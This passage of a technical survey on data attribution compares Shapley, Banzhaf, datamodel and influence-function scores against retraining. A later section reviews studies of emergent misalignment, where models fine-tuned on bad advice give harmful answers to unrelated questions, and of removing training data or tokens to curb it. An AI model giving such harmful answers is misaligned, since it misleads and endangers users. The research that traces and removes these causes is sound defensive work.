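The theorem is about the worst case. A single pair of value functions with equal scores and opposite orders is enough to prove it, so it does not imply that Shapley values are right only half the time in practice. Real value functions come from learning algorithms and real data, which may rule out such pairs.

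### When the ranking is right

Wang and colleagues identify a class of value functions for which the Shapley ranking is always right. In a *monotonically transformed modular function*, each unit has a fixed weight w_i, and the outcome depends only on the total:

v(S) = f(w₀ + sum of w_i over S)

where f never decreases. The running example belongs to this class. Give B a weight of 2 and A1 and A2 a weight of 1 each, and let f be 1 when the total is at least 3 and 0 otherwise.

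If i has a higher weight than j, replacing j with i never lowers v, whatever else is in the subset. The Shapley value of i is therefore at least as high as that of j, and for every k, the k units with the highest Shapley values form the best subset of size k. Removing these k units also does the most harm of any removal of that size, because it leaves the lowest total weight. The same argument works for the Banzhaf value.

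The harm from removing examples depends on f and cannot be determined from the ranking alone. In the running example, B has the highest Shapley value, but the values do not show that removing A1 and A2 together is just as damaging as removing B.

Wang and colleagues show that some standard classifiers fit this description. In a kernel classifier, for example, each training example casts a vote for its own label, weighted by its similarity to the test example. Whether the classifier labels one test example correctly depends only on the sum of these votes. But accuracy on a whole test set is an average over many test examples, each with different weights, and that average need not fit the description.

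Adding a second copy of B takes the running example outside the class. The model now needs at least one A document (A1 or A2) and at least one B document (B1 or B2) to answer correctly. With A1 in the data, replacing A2 with B2 makes the answer correct, so B2 must have a higher weight than A2. With B1 in the data, replacing B2 with A2 makes the answer correct, so A2 must have a higher weight than B2. No weights can satisfy both conditions.

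All four documents now have a Shapley value of 1/4, so all six possible pairs have the same scores. But removing the two A documents or the two B documents eliminates the behavior, while removing any of the other four pairs changes nothing.

### Clean and bad data

A dataset that mixes clean and bad examples is an easier case. Suppose that k examples are clean, and that replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers v, whatever the other examples are. Wang and colleagues prove that choosing the k examples with the highest Shapley values then gives the set of clean examples, which is the best subset of size k. The proof starts from any other subset of that size and replaces its bad examples with clean ones, one at a time.

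This guarantee applies only to that one size. It does not cover which clean examples to keep when there is room for fewer, which is when redundancy matters.

Wang and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They took 200 training examples from each of several datasets, flipped varying numbers of labels, and used Shapley values to select subsets for training logistic regression. With no flipped labels, the selected subsets were only slightly better than an average random subset, and sometimes worse. With many flipped labels, they matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. Performance was measured on the same validation data used to compute the scores, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

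They then tested whether they could predict how well Shapley-based selection would work. They made 200 versions of each dataset, with between 0 and 50% of the labels flipped, and for each version fitted a monotonically transformed modular function to outcomes from sampled subsets. The better the fit, the closer the Shapley selection came to the best subset they had found. When the fit was poor, the selection sometimes did well and sometimes badly, as one would expect if belonging to this class of functions is sufficient but not necessary for Shapley-based selection to work well.

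The check needs no extra training because it reuses the 40,000 outcomes collected to estimate the Shapley values. But the versions of a dataset differed mainly in how many labels were wrong, and more wrong labels could both improve the fit and make selection easier. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence about datasets that differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues also warn against comparing datasets from different domains.

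*Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that depends on redundancy. It applies when more data never lowers v and no two units are complementary. If r is the smallest ratio of any unit's leave-one-out score to what that unit achieves alone, then the top k units under any semivalue achieve at least r² times the best possible outcome for k units.

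For four copies of one observation in the ridge model, r is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so the bound guarantees only 1% of the best outcome, even though every choice of k copies is optimal. Chi and colleagues therefore recommend using the bound to explain failures, not to predict success.

### Linear datamodels

One can choose the scores whose sums best predict v, instead of deriving scores from a rule and hoping that their sums predict it. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) train models on many random subsets, record the outcomes, and fit a function that predicts the outcome from which examples were included. Their *linear datamodel* is an additive predictor whose scores are regression coefficients.

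They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. They fitted a separate regression for each test image, using the same classifiers every time. Each regression predicted the *margin*, the classifier's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. They used LASSO, as Lin and colleagues did for the average marginal effect. Without LASSO's penalty, regressions on all 300,000 classifiers predicted new outcomes less accurately than regressions on 10,000 classifiers with a well-chosen penalty.

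On new random halves of the data, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margin averaged over 100 training runs. This figure pools many test images, so it partly reflects that some images are easier than others. But Ilyas and colleagues also found a clear linear relationship within individual test images.

They also predicted the effects of removing between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full training set, although the regressions were fitted only on random subsets containing half of CIFAR-10 or three quarters of a dataset of satellite photographs. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite photographs.

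The scores helped find small groups of training images on which a prediction depended. For about half of 300 test images, Ilyas and colleagues found 250 or fewer training images whose removal made the classifier misclassify the test image on average. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough, whereas the best competing method needed more than 600. Retraining confirmed over 90% of the groups but could not show that they were the smallest possible. A search based on additive scores may miss a small set of duplicates that each have a score near zero.

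### What the coefficients measure

In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) derive the coefficients of such a regression with unlimited data and no penalty. If each unit is in the training subset independently with probability p, unit i's coefficient is g_i(p), the height of its marginal curve at p. At p = 1/2, the coefficients are therefore the Banzhaf values.

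In the running example at p = 1/2, the coefficients are 1/4 for A1 and A2 and 3/4 for B. The average outcome is 3/8, so the intercept is 3/8 − (1/2)·(1/4 + 1/4 + 3/4) = −1/4.

| Trained on | v | Regression at p = 1/2 | Summed Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| A1 or A2 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| A1, A2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| B and one of A1, A2 | 1 | 3/4 | 5/6 |
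| A1, A2, B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the removal of both A documents, the regression predicts 1/2 and the truth is 0. This is its largest error.

Saunshi and colleagues also give an exact expression for the average squared error. Let u₁, u₂ and u_B be the inclusion indicators of A1, A2 and B, each minus p. At p = 1/2, the running example becomes

v = 3/8 + u₁/4 + u₂/4 + 3u_B/4 − u₁u₂/2 + u₁u_B/2 + u₂u_B/2 − u₁u₂u_B

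Products of different sets of these variables are uncorrelated, so the variance of v is the sum of the variances of the terms. The three single-unit terms contribute 11/64, the three pairs 3/64 and the triple 1/64. A linear regression captures only the single-unit terms, so its average squared error is 4/64 and its R², the share of variance it explains, is 11/15, or about 0.73.

A high R² does not guarantee good predictions for a particular removal. At p = 0.9, the coefficients in the running example are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.99, and R² rises to 0.92. But the prediction after removing both A documents is 0.83, further from the truth than before. Fewer than 1% of training subsets at this rate contain B and neither A document, so a wrong prediction for them adds little to the regression's average error.

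The inclusion rate also determines which copies the regression can detect. If any one of ten copies is enough for a behavior, each has a coefficient of 0.39 at p = 0.1 but only 0.002 at p = 1/2, so small that the LASSO penalty could set all ten to zero. This may explain why, for one test image, Ilyas and colleagues found a set of near-duplicates with a datamodel fitted on subsets containing a tenth of the training data, but not with one fitted on subsets containing half.

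### The Shapley value as a regression

The Shapley value also solves a weighted least-squares problem, on which Fast-DataShapley bases its training objective. The additive predictor must be exact for the empty set and the full set. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) gives the weight of every other subset as proportional to 1/C(n − 2, s − 1), where s is the number of units in the subset.

The weighting favors very small and nearly complete subsets. With 20 units, a subset of one unit has 48,620 times the weight of a subset of ten. The regression that gives the Banzhaf values instead weights every subset equally and has a freely fitted intercept. In the running example, its average squared error over the eight subsets is 1/16, compared with 1/12 for the summed Shapley values. With both A documents removed, the Shapley values predict 2/3, which is worse than the regression's prediction of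 1/2.

Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, credit the Shapley result to Charnes and others in 1988 and the Banzhaf result to Hammer and Holzman. They also prove that every linear rule solves some least-squares problem. Being a best fit in some sense therefore doesn't favor one linear rule over another. The choice depends on whether the subsets a rule's fit emphasizes resemble the removals someone wants to predict.

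Chi and colleagues tested how well summed scores predict a model's performance on sampled subsets. The mean squared error was 0.089 for a fitted linear regression, 0.128 for the Banzhaf value and 2.40 for the Shapley value. This ranking would be expected if most of the test subsets were medium-sized. But the Shapley predictions were off by 1.1 on average, more than the whole range of an accuracy score, so noise or incorrect scaling in the estimated scores is a more likely cause of the large error than the Shapley rule itself.

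### Why additive predictions often work

Training a neural network is complicated, so it is surprising that adding up fixed scores can predict its result at all. Saunshi and colleagues propose an explanation based on *noise stability*, which measures how similar v is on two overlapping subsets. The first subset, S, is drawn at random. The second, S′, is made by keeping each unit's status in S (in or out) with probability ρ and redrawing it otherwise.

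If v is additive, the correlation between v(S) and v(S′) is exactly ρ. The part of v that comes from products of k units contributes a correlation of only ρ^k, because all k units must keep their status. In the running example with p and ρ both 1/2, the correlation is

(11·(1/2) + 3·(1/4) + 1·(1/8))/15 = 0.425

This is close to the maximum of 0.5 because most of the variance comes from single units.

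Saunshi and colleagues argue that models trained on S and S′ should behave similarly given enough data, because the two sets share a common core and differ only in what was randomly added to it. They prove that if v(S) and v(S′) are similar enough, a linear regression must fit well. They also show how to estimate the quality of the fit without running the regression, by measuring the stability at a few values of ρ and calculating how much of it comes from single units. The number of training runs needed does not grow with the size of the dataset. For almost half of 1,000 test images, they estimated that a linear fit would leave less than 10% unexplained.

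That figure is less impressive than it sounds because it is a share of the average squared margin, which includes the constant part of v. Suppose a test image has an average margin of 10, with a standard deviation of 1 across training subsets. A linear fit would leave less than 1% unexplained even if it predicted none of the variation. The same problem affects the finding that linear fits are worst for images near the decision boundary, because the average margin there is close to zero. The argument from shared data also has this weakness, since two models may behave alike only because the outcome hardly depends on which data they were trained on.

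Wang and colleagues use the correlation itself, which leaves out the constant part. They prove that the unexplained share of the variance is at most (1 − r)/(1 − ρ²), where r is the correlation between v(S) and v(S′). But r is never above ρ, so this bound is never below 1/2 and cannot certify a good fit. Treating the single-unit part separately gives a much tighter bound:

unexplained share ≤ (ρ − r)/(ρ − ρ²)

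For the running example this is 0.075/0.25 = 0.30, and the true share is 4/15, or 0.27.

### Groups and the choice of scale

Scores that fit random subsets well can still be very wrong about the effect of removing a group. Suppose a behavior appears when more than half of 11 relevant documents are in the training data. If random subsets include each document with probability p = 0.9, a document changes the outcome only when exactly five of the other ten are present, so each coefficient is about 0.0015. Removing six of the 11 from the full data eliminates the behavior, but the coefficients predict a drop of only 0.009.

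Saunshi and colleagues use a threshold of this kind to show that a group's effect can exceed the sum of its members' effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size. But the rate in their lemma is too high. When two of three documents are needed, the lemma implies a factor of at least 8.3 at p = 0.9, whereas the actual factor is 1.8.

A probability near 1 cannot rise much further, so later copies of a document seem to add nothing, even though the margin can keep rising. Ilyas and colleagues predicted margins instead of probabilities, which seems to have avoided such errors. If the probability of a correct answer is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the documents present, its log odds are exactly additive.

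The running example could behave this way. Suppose the log odds of a correct answer are

8·a1 + 8·a2 + 16·b − 20

With all three documents, the log odds are 12, and the model is almost always right. Removing A1 lowers them to 4, and the model is still right 98% of the time. Removing both A documents lowers them to −4, and the model is right only 2% of the time. One log-odds score per document correctly predicts the effect of every removal, including the joint removal that the scores for v got wrong. This works only if the second copy raises the log odds as much as the first, which a developer would have to check by retraining.

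Changing the scale of v helps only when v belongs to Wang and colleagues' class. When both facts have two copies, no increasing transformation makes v additive, because no set of weights puts the pairs in the order that v gives them.

Heidari and colleagues' arithmetic task has this structure. In the largest version, the model needed two relations, and three interchangeable units taught each one. A linear datamodel left 69% of the variation unexplained when fitted to 512 subsets and about 67% when fitted to 1,024, so more training runs would probably have helped very little. They designed that task to contain strong interactions. In a more ordinary test, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on subsets of facts about sport and music, and a linear datamodel left 42% of the variation on new subsets unexplained.

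## Retraining tests of the competing scores

Researchers have tested scores in four main ways: looking for mislabeled examples, removing the highest- or lowest-scored data, selecting a subset of fixed size, and predicting the results of training on random subsets. Each test depends on different properties of the scores, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

### Finding mislabeled examples

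In this test, researchers flip some of the labels, score all the examples and check whether the flipped ones score lowest. A method that gave every correctly labeled example a 1 and every mislabeled one a 0 would pass perfectly. But its scores wouldn't help researchers choose among the correctly labeled examples or predict how much worse the model would perform without them.

Ghorbani and Zou tested how quickly the scores find mislabeled examples on three datasets, each with a different model. Inspecting examples from the lowest Shapley value upward found the wrong labels soonest in all three cases. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for logistic regression but did about as well as random inspection for the other two models.

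*Scalability vs. Utility* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2021) made a broader comparison between leave-one-out and several versions of the Shapley value, including the exact formula for nearest-neighbor classifiers. On a dataset of clothing images with 10% of the labels flipped, all the Shapley versions found the errors faster than leave-one-out, and the nearest-neighbor version found them fastest.

A related experiment shows how averaging over validation images can hide bad data. The researchers trained a classifier on 10,000 images of digits, of which 10% were watermarks, unusual images that a model's owner inserts to prove ownership later. Scores averaged over all validation images did not separate the watermarks from ordinary images, because both often scored low. Using each training image's highest score for any single validation image did separate them, because an ordinary image usually helps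 with at least one validation image and a watermark helps with none.

Wang and Jia used neural networks to compare the Banzhaf value with other semivalues on 13 datasets. In one experiment, they flipped 10% of the labels and marked the lowest-scoring 10% of examples as errors. The F1 score then equals the share of flipped labels found, and random marking would average 0.10. In another experiment, they rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, used them as each example's probability of being selected during training, and measured accuracy on separate test data.

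| Dataset | Errors found, Banzhaf | Errors found, Shapley | Errors found, leave-one-out | Accuracy, Banzhaf weights | Accuracy, Shapley weights | Accuracy, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 74.5% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 59.1% | 58.1% | 58.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 64.2% | 63.5% | 60.9% |
| Click | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 60.0% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
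| Fraud | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 92.3% | 89.9% | 90.6% |
| Creditcard | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 66.0% | 65.4% | 63.2% |
| Vehicle | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 81.4% | 80.8% | 79.1% |
| Apsfail | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 92.5% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Phoneme | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 77.8% | 77.0% | 75.8% |
| Wind | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 83.2% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Pol | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 85.6% | 83.6% | 84.1% |
| CPU | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 89.6% | 89.4% | 89.5% |
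| 2DPlanes | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 82.9% |

In Wang and Jia's tests, the Shapley value found more errors on average than the Banzhaf value, 0.35 against 0.33. The Banzhaf value did better on eight datasets and worse on only four, but it usually won by less than it lost by. Wang and Jia still conclude that it was the best overall at finding errors. Some versions of Beta Shapley, which they ran only on the nine smaller datasets, were also competitive. Leave-one-out averaged 0.12, barely better than chance.

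The results for weighted training look quite different. Banzhaf weights gave higher accuracy than Shapley weights on 12 of 13 datasets and tied on the other. On the Fraud data, the Shapley value found 65% of the errors and the Banzhaf value 47%, yet training with Shapley weights was worse than ignoring the scores. Finding errors depends only on which examples fall in the lowest tenth, whereas weighting depends on the distances between all the scores. After rescaling, one unusually high score can push every other weight toward zero.

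### Removing the highest- or lowest-scored data

A *removal curve* shows how a model's performance changes as researchers remove training examples in order of their scores and retrain the model after each removal. Ghorbani and Zou drew such curves for predicting breast and skin cancer from the records of 1,000 patients per disease, half of whom later received the diagnosis. Logistic regression trained on all the training data had an accuracy of 68.7% on held-out patients for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer. Accuracy fell when they removed the patients with the highest Shapley values first and rose when they removed those with the lowest first.

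They also used the scores to choose new patients. They trained a second model to predict a patient's Shapley value from the patient's record and applied it to 2,000 candidates. Adding the candidates with the highest predicted Shapley values improved accuracy faster than adding candidates at random or by predicted leave-one-out scores.

These curves are good evidence that the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked examples differ, but weaker evidence that one rule is better than another. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value all rank B first and A1 and A2 tied for last in the running example, so their removal curves are the same.

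The 2021 comparison includes a removal test. It trained a classifier on 1,000 handwritten digits from one collection, either MNIST or USPS, and tested it on the other. It scored each training image by its effect on accuracy in the target collection, kept only the images with positive scores, and retrained the classifier on them.

| Training data | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 31.7% | 23.4% |
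| Positive leave-one-out score | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Positive Shapley value, by sampling | 44.9% | 29.6% |
| Positive leave-one-out score, nearest neighbors | 37.4% | 24.5% |
| Positive Shapley value, nearest neighbors | 47.0% | 29.8% |

The Shapley value was clearly better here, though part of its advantage may come from the rule for keeping images. Removing one of 1,000 images often leaves accuracy unchanged, so leave-one-out probably gave many useful but redundant images a score of zero, and the rule discarded them. In the running example, the same rule would discard both A documents under leave-one-out but keep all three documents under the Shapley value.

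### Choosing a subset of fixed size

Selecting examples is harder than removing errors because the selected examples must work well together. Choosing those with the highest Shapley values can be no better than choosing at random, especially when few labels are wrong. Tian and colleagues aimed to explain when selection by Shapley value works and to fix it when it doesn't.

They call v *Shapley-informative* at size m if, for nearly all random subsets S of m units, one can approximate v(S) from the sum of the Shapley values in S. The approximation need not be linear in that sum. In the running example, a threshold is enough, because a subset produces the behavior exactly when its Shapley values add up to at least 5/6, and every other subset has a sum of at most 2/3.

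Accuracy on a whole validation set usually lacks this property, because two subsets with the same sum can cover different questions. Tian and colleagues argue that correctness on a single validation example usually has it. They assume that each training example is *consistent*, meaning it either never turns a correct answer into a wrong one or never turns a wrong answer into a correct one. They checked this assumption by sampling 10,000 marginal contributions for each pair of training and validation examples in the Wind data. The median training example broke it about once in 4,000 samples, and the worst about once in 600.

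From this assumption they prove that subsets that succeed have a higher average sum of Shapley values than subsets that fail. They then give a bound on how often the best threshold is wrong:

δ = exp(−γ²/(8V + (4/3)·φ_max·γ))

Here γ is the gap between the two averages, V is the variance of the sum over random subsets, and φ_max is the largest absolute Shapley value.

This bound is much weaker than they suggest. For an example with γ = 0.25, V = 0.0109 and φ_max = 0.0105, they report an error rate of about 0.004, but the formula gives 0.50. The gap between the averages can be large relative to the spread of the sums only if nearly all subsets have the same outcome. When half of them succeed, γ² is at most 4V, so the bound is at least exp(−1/2), or about 0.61, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing.

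Consistency is also not sufficient. In the version of the running example with two copies of each fact, no document makes a correct answer wrong. All six pairs have the same summed Shapley value, but only four produce the behavior, so any threshold is wrong for at least a third of the pairs. The better evidence for Tian and colleagues' claim is their plot of sums against outcomes for a single validation example, in which a threshold separated successes from failures well.

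Their selection method, *NASH*, computes separate Shapley values for each validation example, which requires no extra training. It then looks for the subset M of the required size with the lowest total penalty:

sum over validation examples of exp(−λ · sum of M's Shapley values for that example)

The constant λ controls how quickly additional support for the same validation example loses value. If the penalty were linear, the method would reduce to ordinary Shapley selection because of the linearity axiom.

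In the earlier three-contributor case, contributors 1 and 2 hold identical data. Their overall Shapley values are equal, but their values for single questions differ.

| | First third of questions | Second third | Last third | Penalty with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | |
| Contributor 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | |
| Contributor 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| 1 and 2 together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.27 |
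| 1 and 3 together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.87 |

NASH correctly selects contributors 1 and 3 for any positive λ. But it cannot resolve redundancy within a single question. The version with two copies of each fact has only one question, so all six pairs have the same penalty.

NASH builds the subset greedily, adding whichever example lowers the penalty most. If no Shapley value is negative, this achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement. Real datasets contain harmful examples with negative values, so the guarantee does not apply to them directly. The greedy subsets still scored far better on this objective than 100,000 random ones. Once the Shapley values were available, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples with 5,000 validation examples took less than a minute.

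Tian and colleagues tested NASH with logistic regression on three datasets of 200 training examples, and with the language models BERT and Llama-2-7B on larger text-classification datasets. In their main experiments, NASH gave higher accuracy than random selection and ordinary Shapley selection at every subset size. They report the gains only as curves. Ordinary Shapley selection improved as they flipped more labels, up to 30%, but NASH stayed ahead. NASH also improved selection by the Banzhaf value and by several versions of Beta Shapley. Among the semivalues combined with NASH, the Shapley value did best overall, and those that emphasize large subsets did poorly even for large selections.

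These results have two limitations. The researchers computed the scores and measured the final accuracy on the same validation examples, which favors a method that fits those examples one by one. For the language models, they also estimated Shapley values with FreeShap, which replaces repeated fine-tuning with a faster substitute model. The 7-billion-parameter experiment therefore shows that the scores helped with selection, but not that they match the Shapley values from actual fine-tuning.

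### Predicting outcomes on random subsets

The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) measures how well summed scores predict the results of retraining. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, usually all of the same size, and train a model on each. For each test example, they compute the rank correlation across subsets between the actual outcome and the sum of the subset's scores, then average the correlations over many test examples.

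With subsets of two documents, the running example gives:

| Subset | v | Leave-one-out sum | Shapley sum | Banzhaf sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A1, B | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| A2, B | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |

All three rules rank the subsets correctly, so each has an LDS of 1. But a subset of two documents leaves out only one, so this test never removes A1 and A2 together, the removal that leave-one-out gets wrong. If we include all eight subsets, the LDS falls to 0.77 for leave-one-out and 0.86 for both the Shapley and Banzhaf values. The Shapley and Banzhaf values always have the same LDS here because their sums rank the subsets in the same order.

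Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, a software library for data attribution, compared the LDS with two other tests. One was the correlation between estimated and actual leave-one-out effects, and the other was finding mislabeled examples. They left out the Shapley and Banzhaf values because of the cost of retraining. Their methods included TRAK, which treats a neural network as approximately linear in its parameters and compresses each example's gradient by random projection. For neural networks they summarized the results as follows:

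| Method | Leave-one-out effects | LDS | Finding mislabeled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function with explicit Hessian | like random | like random | like random |
| Influence function with conjugate gradients | like random | better than random | better than random |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | like random | better than random | like random |
| TRAK | like random | much better than random | much better than random |

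All the methods predicted the effect of removing one training example when the model was a logistic regression, but none did when it was a neural network, perhaps because training noise hides so small an effect. Unlike the other two tests, the mislabeling test ranked examples by *self-influence*, the estimated effect of an example on its own loss, and inspected the highest first. A good result on this test shows that a method can find unusual examples, which is only loosely connected to predicting the model's behavior on other inputs.

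MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole of training, achieves far higher LDS values than earlier methods. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by retraining models without random sets containing 1% of the training data, keeping the initial parameters and data order fixed. They compared it with TRAK and an influence function that uses EK-FAC, an efficient approximation of the Hessian. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached 0.96 and the existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing.

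Quirke and colleagues obtained similar results in 2026 when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They used 50 test examples and 400 retrained models.

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 |
| SOURCE, which approximates differentiation through training in a few segments | 0.39 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar, an influence method with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Part of the gap arises because MAGIC predicts how one particular run would have changed, which is what a test with fixed randomness measures. A method that estimates average effects over many runs cannot reach a correlation of 1 on such a test, even if its estimates are perfect. For example, if average effects account for a tenth of the variation between subsets and the peculiarities of the run account for the rest, perfect estimates of the average effects would have a correlation of only 0.32 with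 the outcomes. These results therefore do not show that MAGIC has as large an advantage in predicting the next run.

### Random subsets and chosen groups

A near-perfect LDS, like a high R², doesn't establish that the scores predict the effect of removing a particular group. An investigator who suspects a set of near-duplicates wants to remove exactly that set, but the test removes random subsets. If each subset is a random 1% of the data, about one in 10,000 includes both members of a given pair of duplicates. If ten copies support a behavior, about one in 10^20 includes them all. Removing a random half of the data instead raises the chance of removing all ten to about one in 1,000, so 400 retrainings would have roughly a one-in-three chance of including even one such case.

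Rank correlation can also miss errors in magnitude. In the ridge model, the summed influence estimates correctly rank the effects of removing one, two, three and four copies, so their rank correlation with the actual effects is 1. But the sum for removing all four copies is only a fifth of the actual effect.

Influence functions work best when the training loss is convex, as in logistic regression. Ilyas and Engstrom cite work including a 2019 study by Koh and others as evidence that influence estimates in such settings are nearly perfect for many choices of which data to include. The ridge model's loss is also convex, however, so convexity alone does not prevent errors when the group consists of copies. For neural networks, Ilyas and Engstrom cite later studies in which influence estimates correlated only moderately with actual effects and had large absolute errors.

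Removing the top-ranked examples together and retraining tests a chosen group directly. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in *DAUNCE* for abilities that developers want a model to have. Their method trains many slightly perturbed models and scores a training example by how closely its loss varies with the test example's loss across those models. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 mathematics examples, removed between 500 and 3,000 top-ranked ones, and retrained. Performance fell more than it did after removals chosen using LoGra, a method that compresses gradients. For an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained to follow instructions, the two methods differed clearly only after they removed more than 5,000 of 20,000 examples.

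Pan and colleagues tested only on problems that the original model had solved. A retrained model can get some of them wrong by chance, so the difference between the two methods is more informative than the size of the decline.

### Removing data from a language model's fine-tuning set

Several studies from 2026 apply this test to unwanted behavior, mostly to *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, tends to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

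In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions, ten times each, and another language model judged whether the answers were misaligned. They ranked the training examples by their estimated influence on misalignment, removed a fifth of them, and retrained 12 times with different random seeds.

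| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| Without a random fifth | almost unchanged |
| Without the most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Without the least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| Without the fifth rated most harmful by a classifier | no significant change |
| Without the fifth rated least harmful by a classifier | about 47% |

The influence scores thus contained information that the harmfulness ratings lacked. Those ratings came from WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. When the researchers mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. Filtering by influence still changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard's ratings. Identifying bad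 examples is therefore a different task from identifying the examples that cause a behavior, even when the behavior comes from bad examples.

The reduction from 45% to 40% is small, probably because the examples are redundant. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. Removing a fifth leaves about 4,700 examples, many times more than the model needs to learn the behavior. Even training on only the least influential examples produced a misaligned model.

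The scores also distinguished between examples in the middle of the ranking. Paulo and colleagues divided the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained a separate model on each. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, training on the most influential group raised the misalignment rate by 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential group lowered it by 20. Scores computed on one model also worked for other models, but less well than those models' own scores. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses a similar design for sycophancy and an "evil" trait, and also finds that examples within the same category differ in how much they contribute.

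In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) measured redundancy without using scores. Epifano fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. Some versions of the training data omitted a random part of the bad advice, and others replaced the same examples with corrected answers. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

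| Share of bad advice changed | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad examples lowered the rate by 2.2 percentage points. The drop would have been about 14 points if the examples had equal and additive effects and the model would be harmless without them. Correction worked much better, perhaps because it adds evidence against the behavior as well as removing evidence for it. None of the rules for dividing responsibility measures the effect of correction, because v(S) depends only on which examples are present, not on what might replace them.

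In another test that Epifano summarizes, Lee and others (2026) studied seven behaviors that OLMo 3 acquired in fine-tuning. They removed the 10% or 25% of documents that several attribution methods ranked highest. For six of the seven behaviors, this worked no better than removing documents at random. Lee and others suggest that the fine-tuning data brought out these behaviors instead of teaching them. Filtering with the same methods did eliminate emergent misalignment when the training data mixed risky financial advice with ordinary conversations, a case where a distinct part of the data was responsible.

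Removing individual tokens from the training targets has produced much larger effects than deleting whole documents. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) scored each token by how much fine-tuning had raised its likelihood. They then fine-tuned again with the highest-scoring tokens masked, so that the model wasn't trained to predict them. Misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while masking the same number of random tokens had no effect. In Llama, the highest-scoring tokens seemed to express confidence more than medical content. Masking can remove such a feature from every document, whereas deleting some documents leaves it in the others.

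Quirke and colleagues also removed tokens, to reduce dangerous knowledge. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly from text related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to find the 10% that contributed most to its performance on biosecurity questions. Retraining without those tokens raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%.

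Paulo and colleagues, Masud and Parvez, and Quirke and colleagues all computed their scores from gradients or token likelihoods. They did not test the Shapley or Banzhaf value, so we can't tell from their results whether either would identify the responsible data better. Estimating these values by retraining would take a lot of compute. Under Wang and Jia's bound, estimating every Banzhaf value to within 0.1 for the 5,900 examples of career advice would take about 42,500 fine-tuning runs. An error of 0.1 is twice the 5-point change in the misalignment rate that Paulo and colleagues achieved by removing the most influential fifth of the data.

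## Predictors that include joint effects

One can score pairs of units as well as single units, or predict v(S) directly for any subset S. The simplest pair score is an *interaction index*, which averages a pair's second difference over the subsets of the other units. The Banzhaf version weights all these subsets equally, while the Shapley version gives each subset size the same total weight.

In the running example, the second difference of A1 and A2 is 0 without B and −1 with B, so their index is −1/2. The second difference of A1 and B is +1 without A2 and 0 with A2, so their index is +1/2. The index of A2 and B is also +1/2. Both versions give the same numbers here because only one document is left outside each pair.

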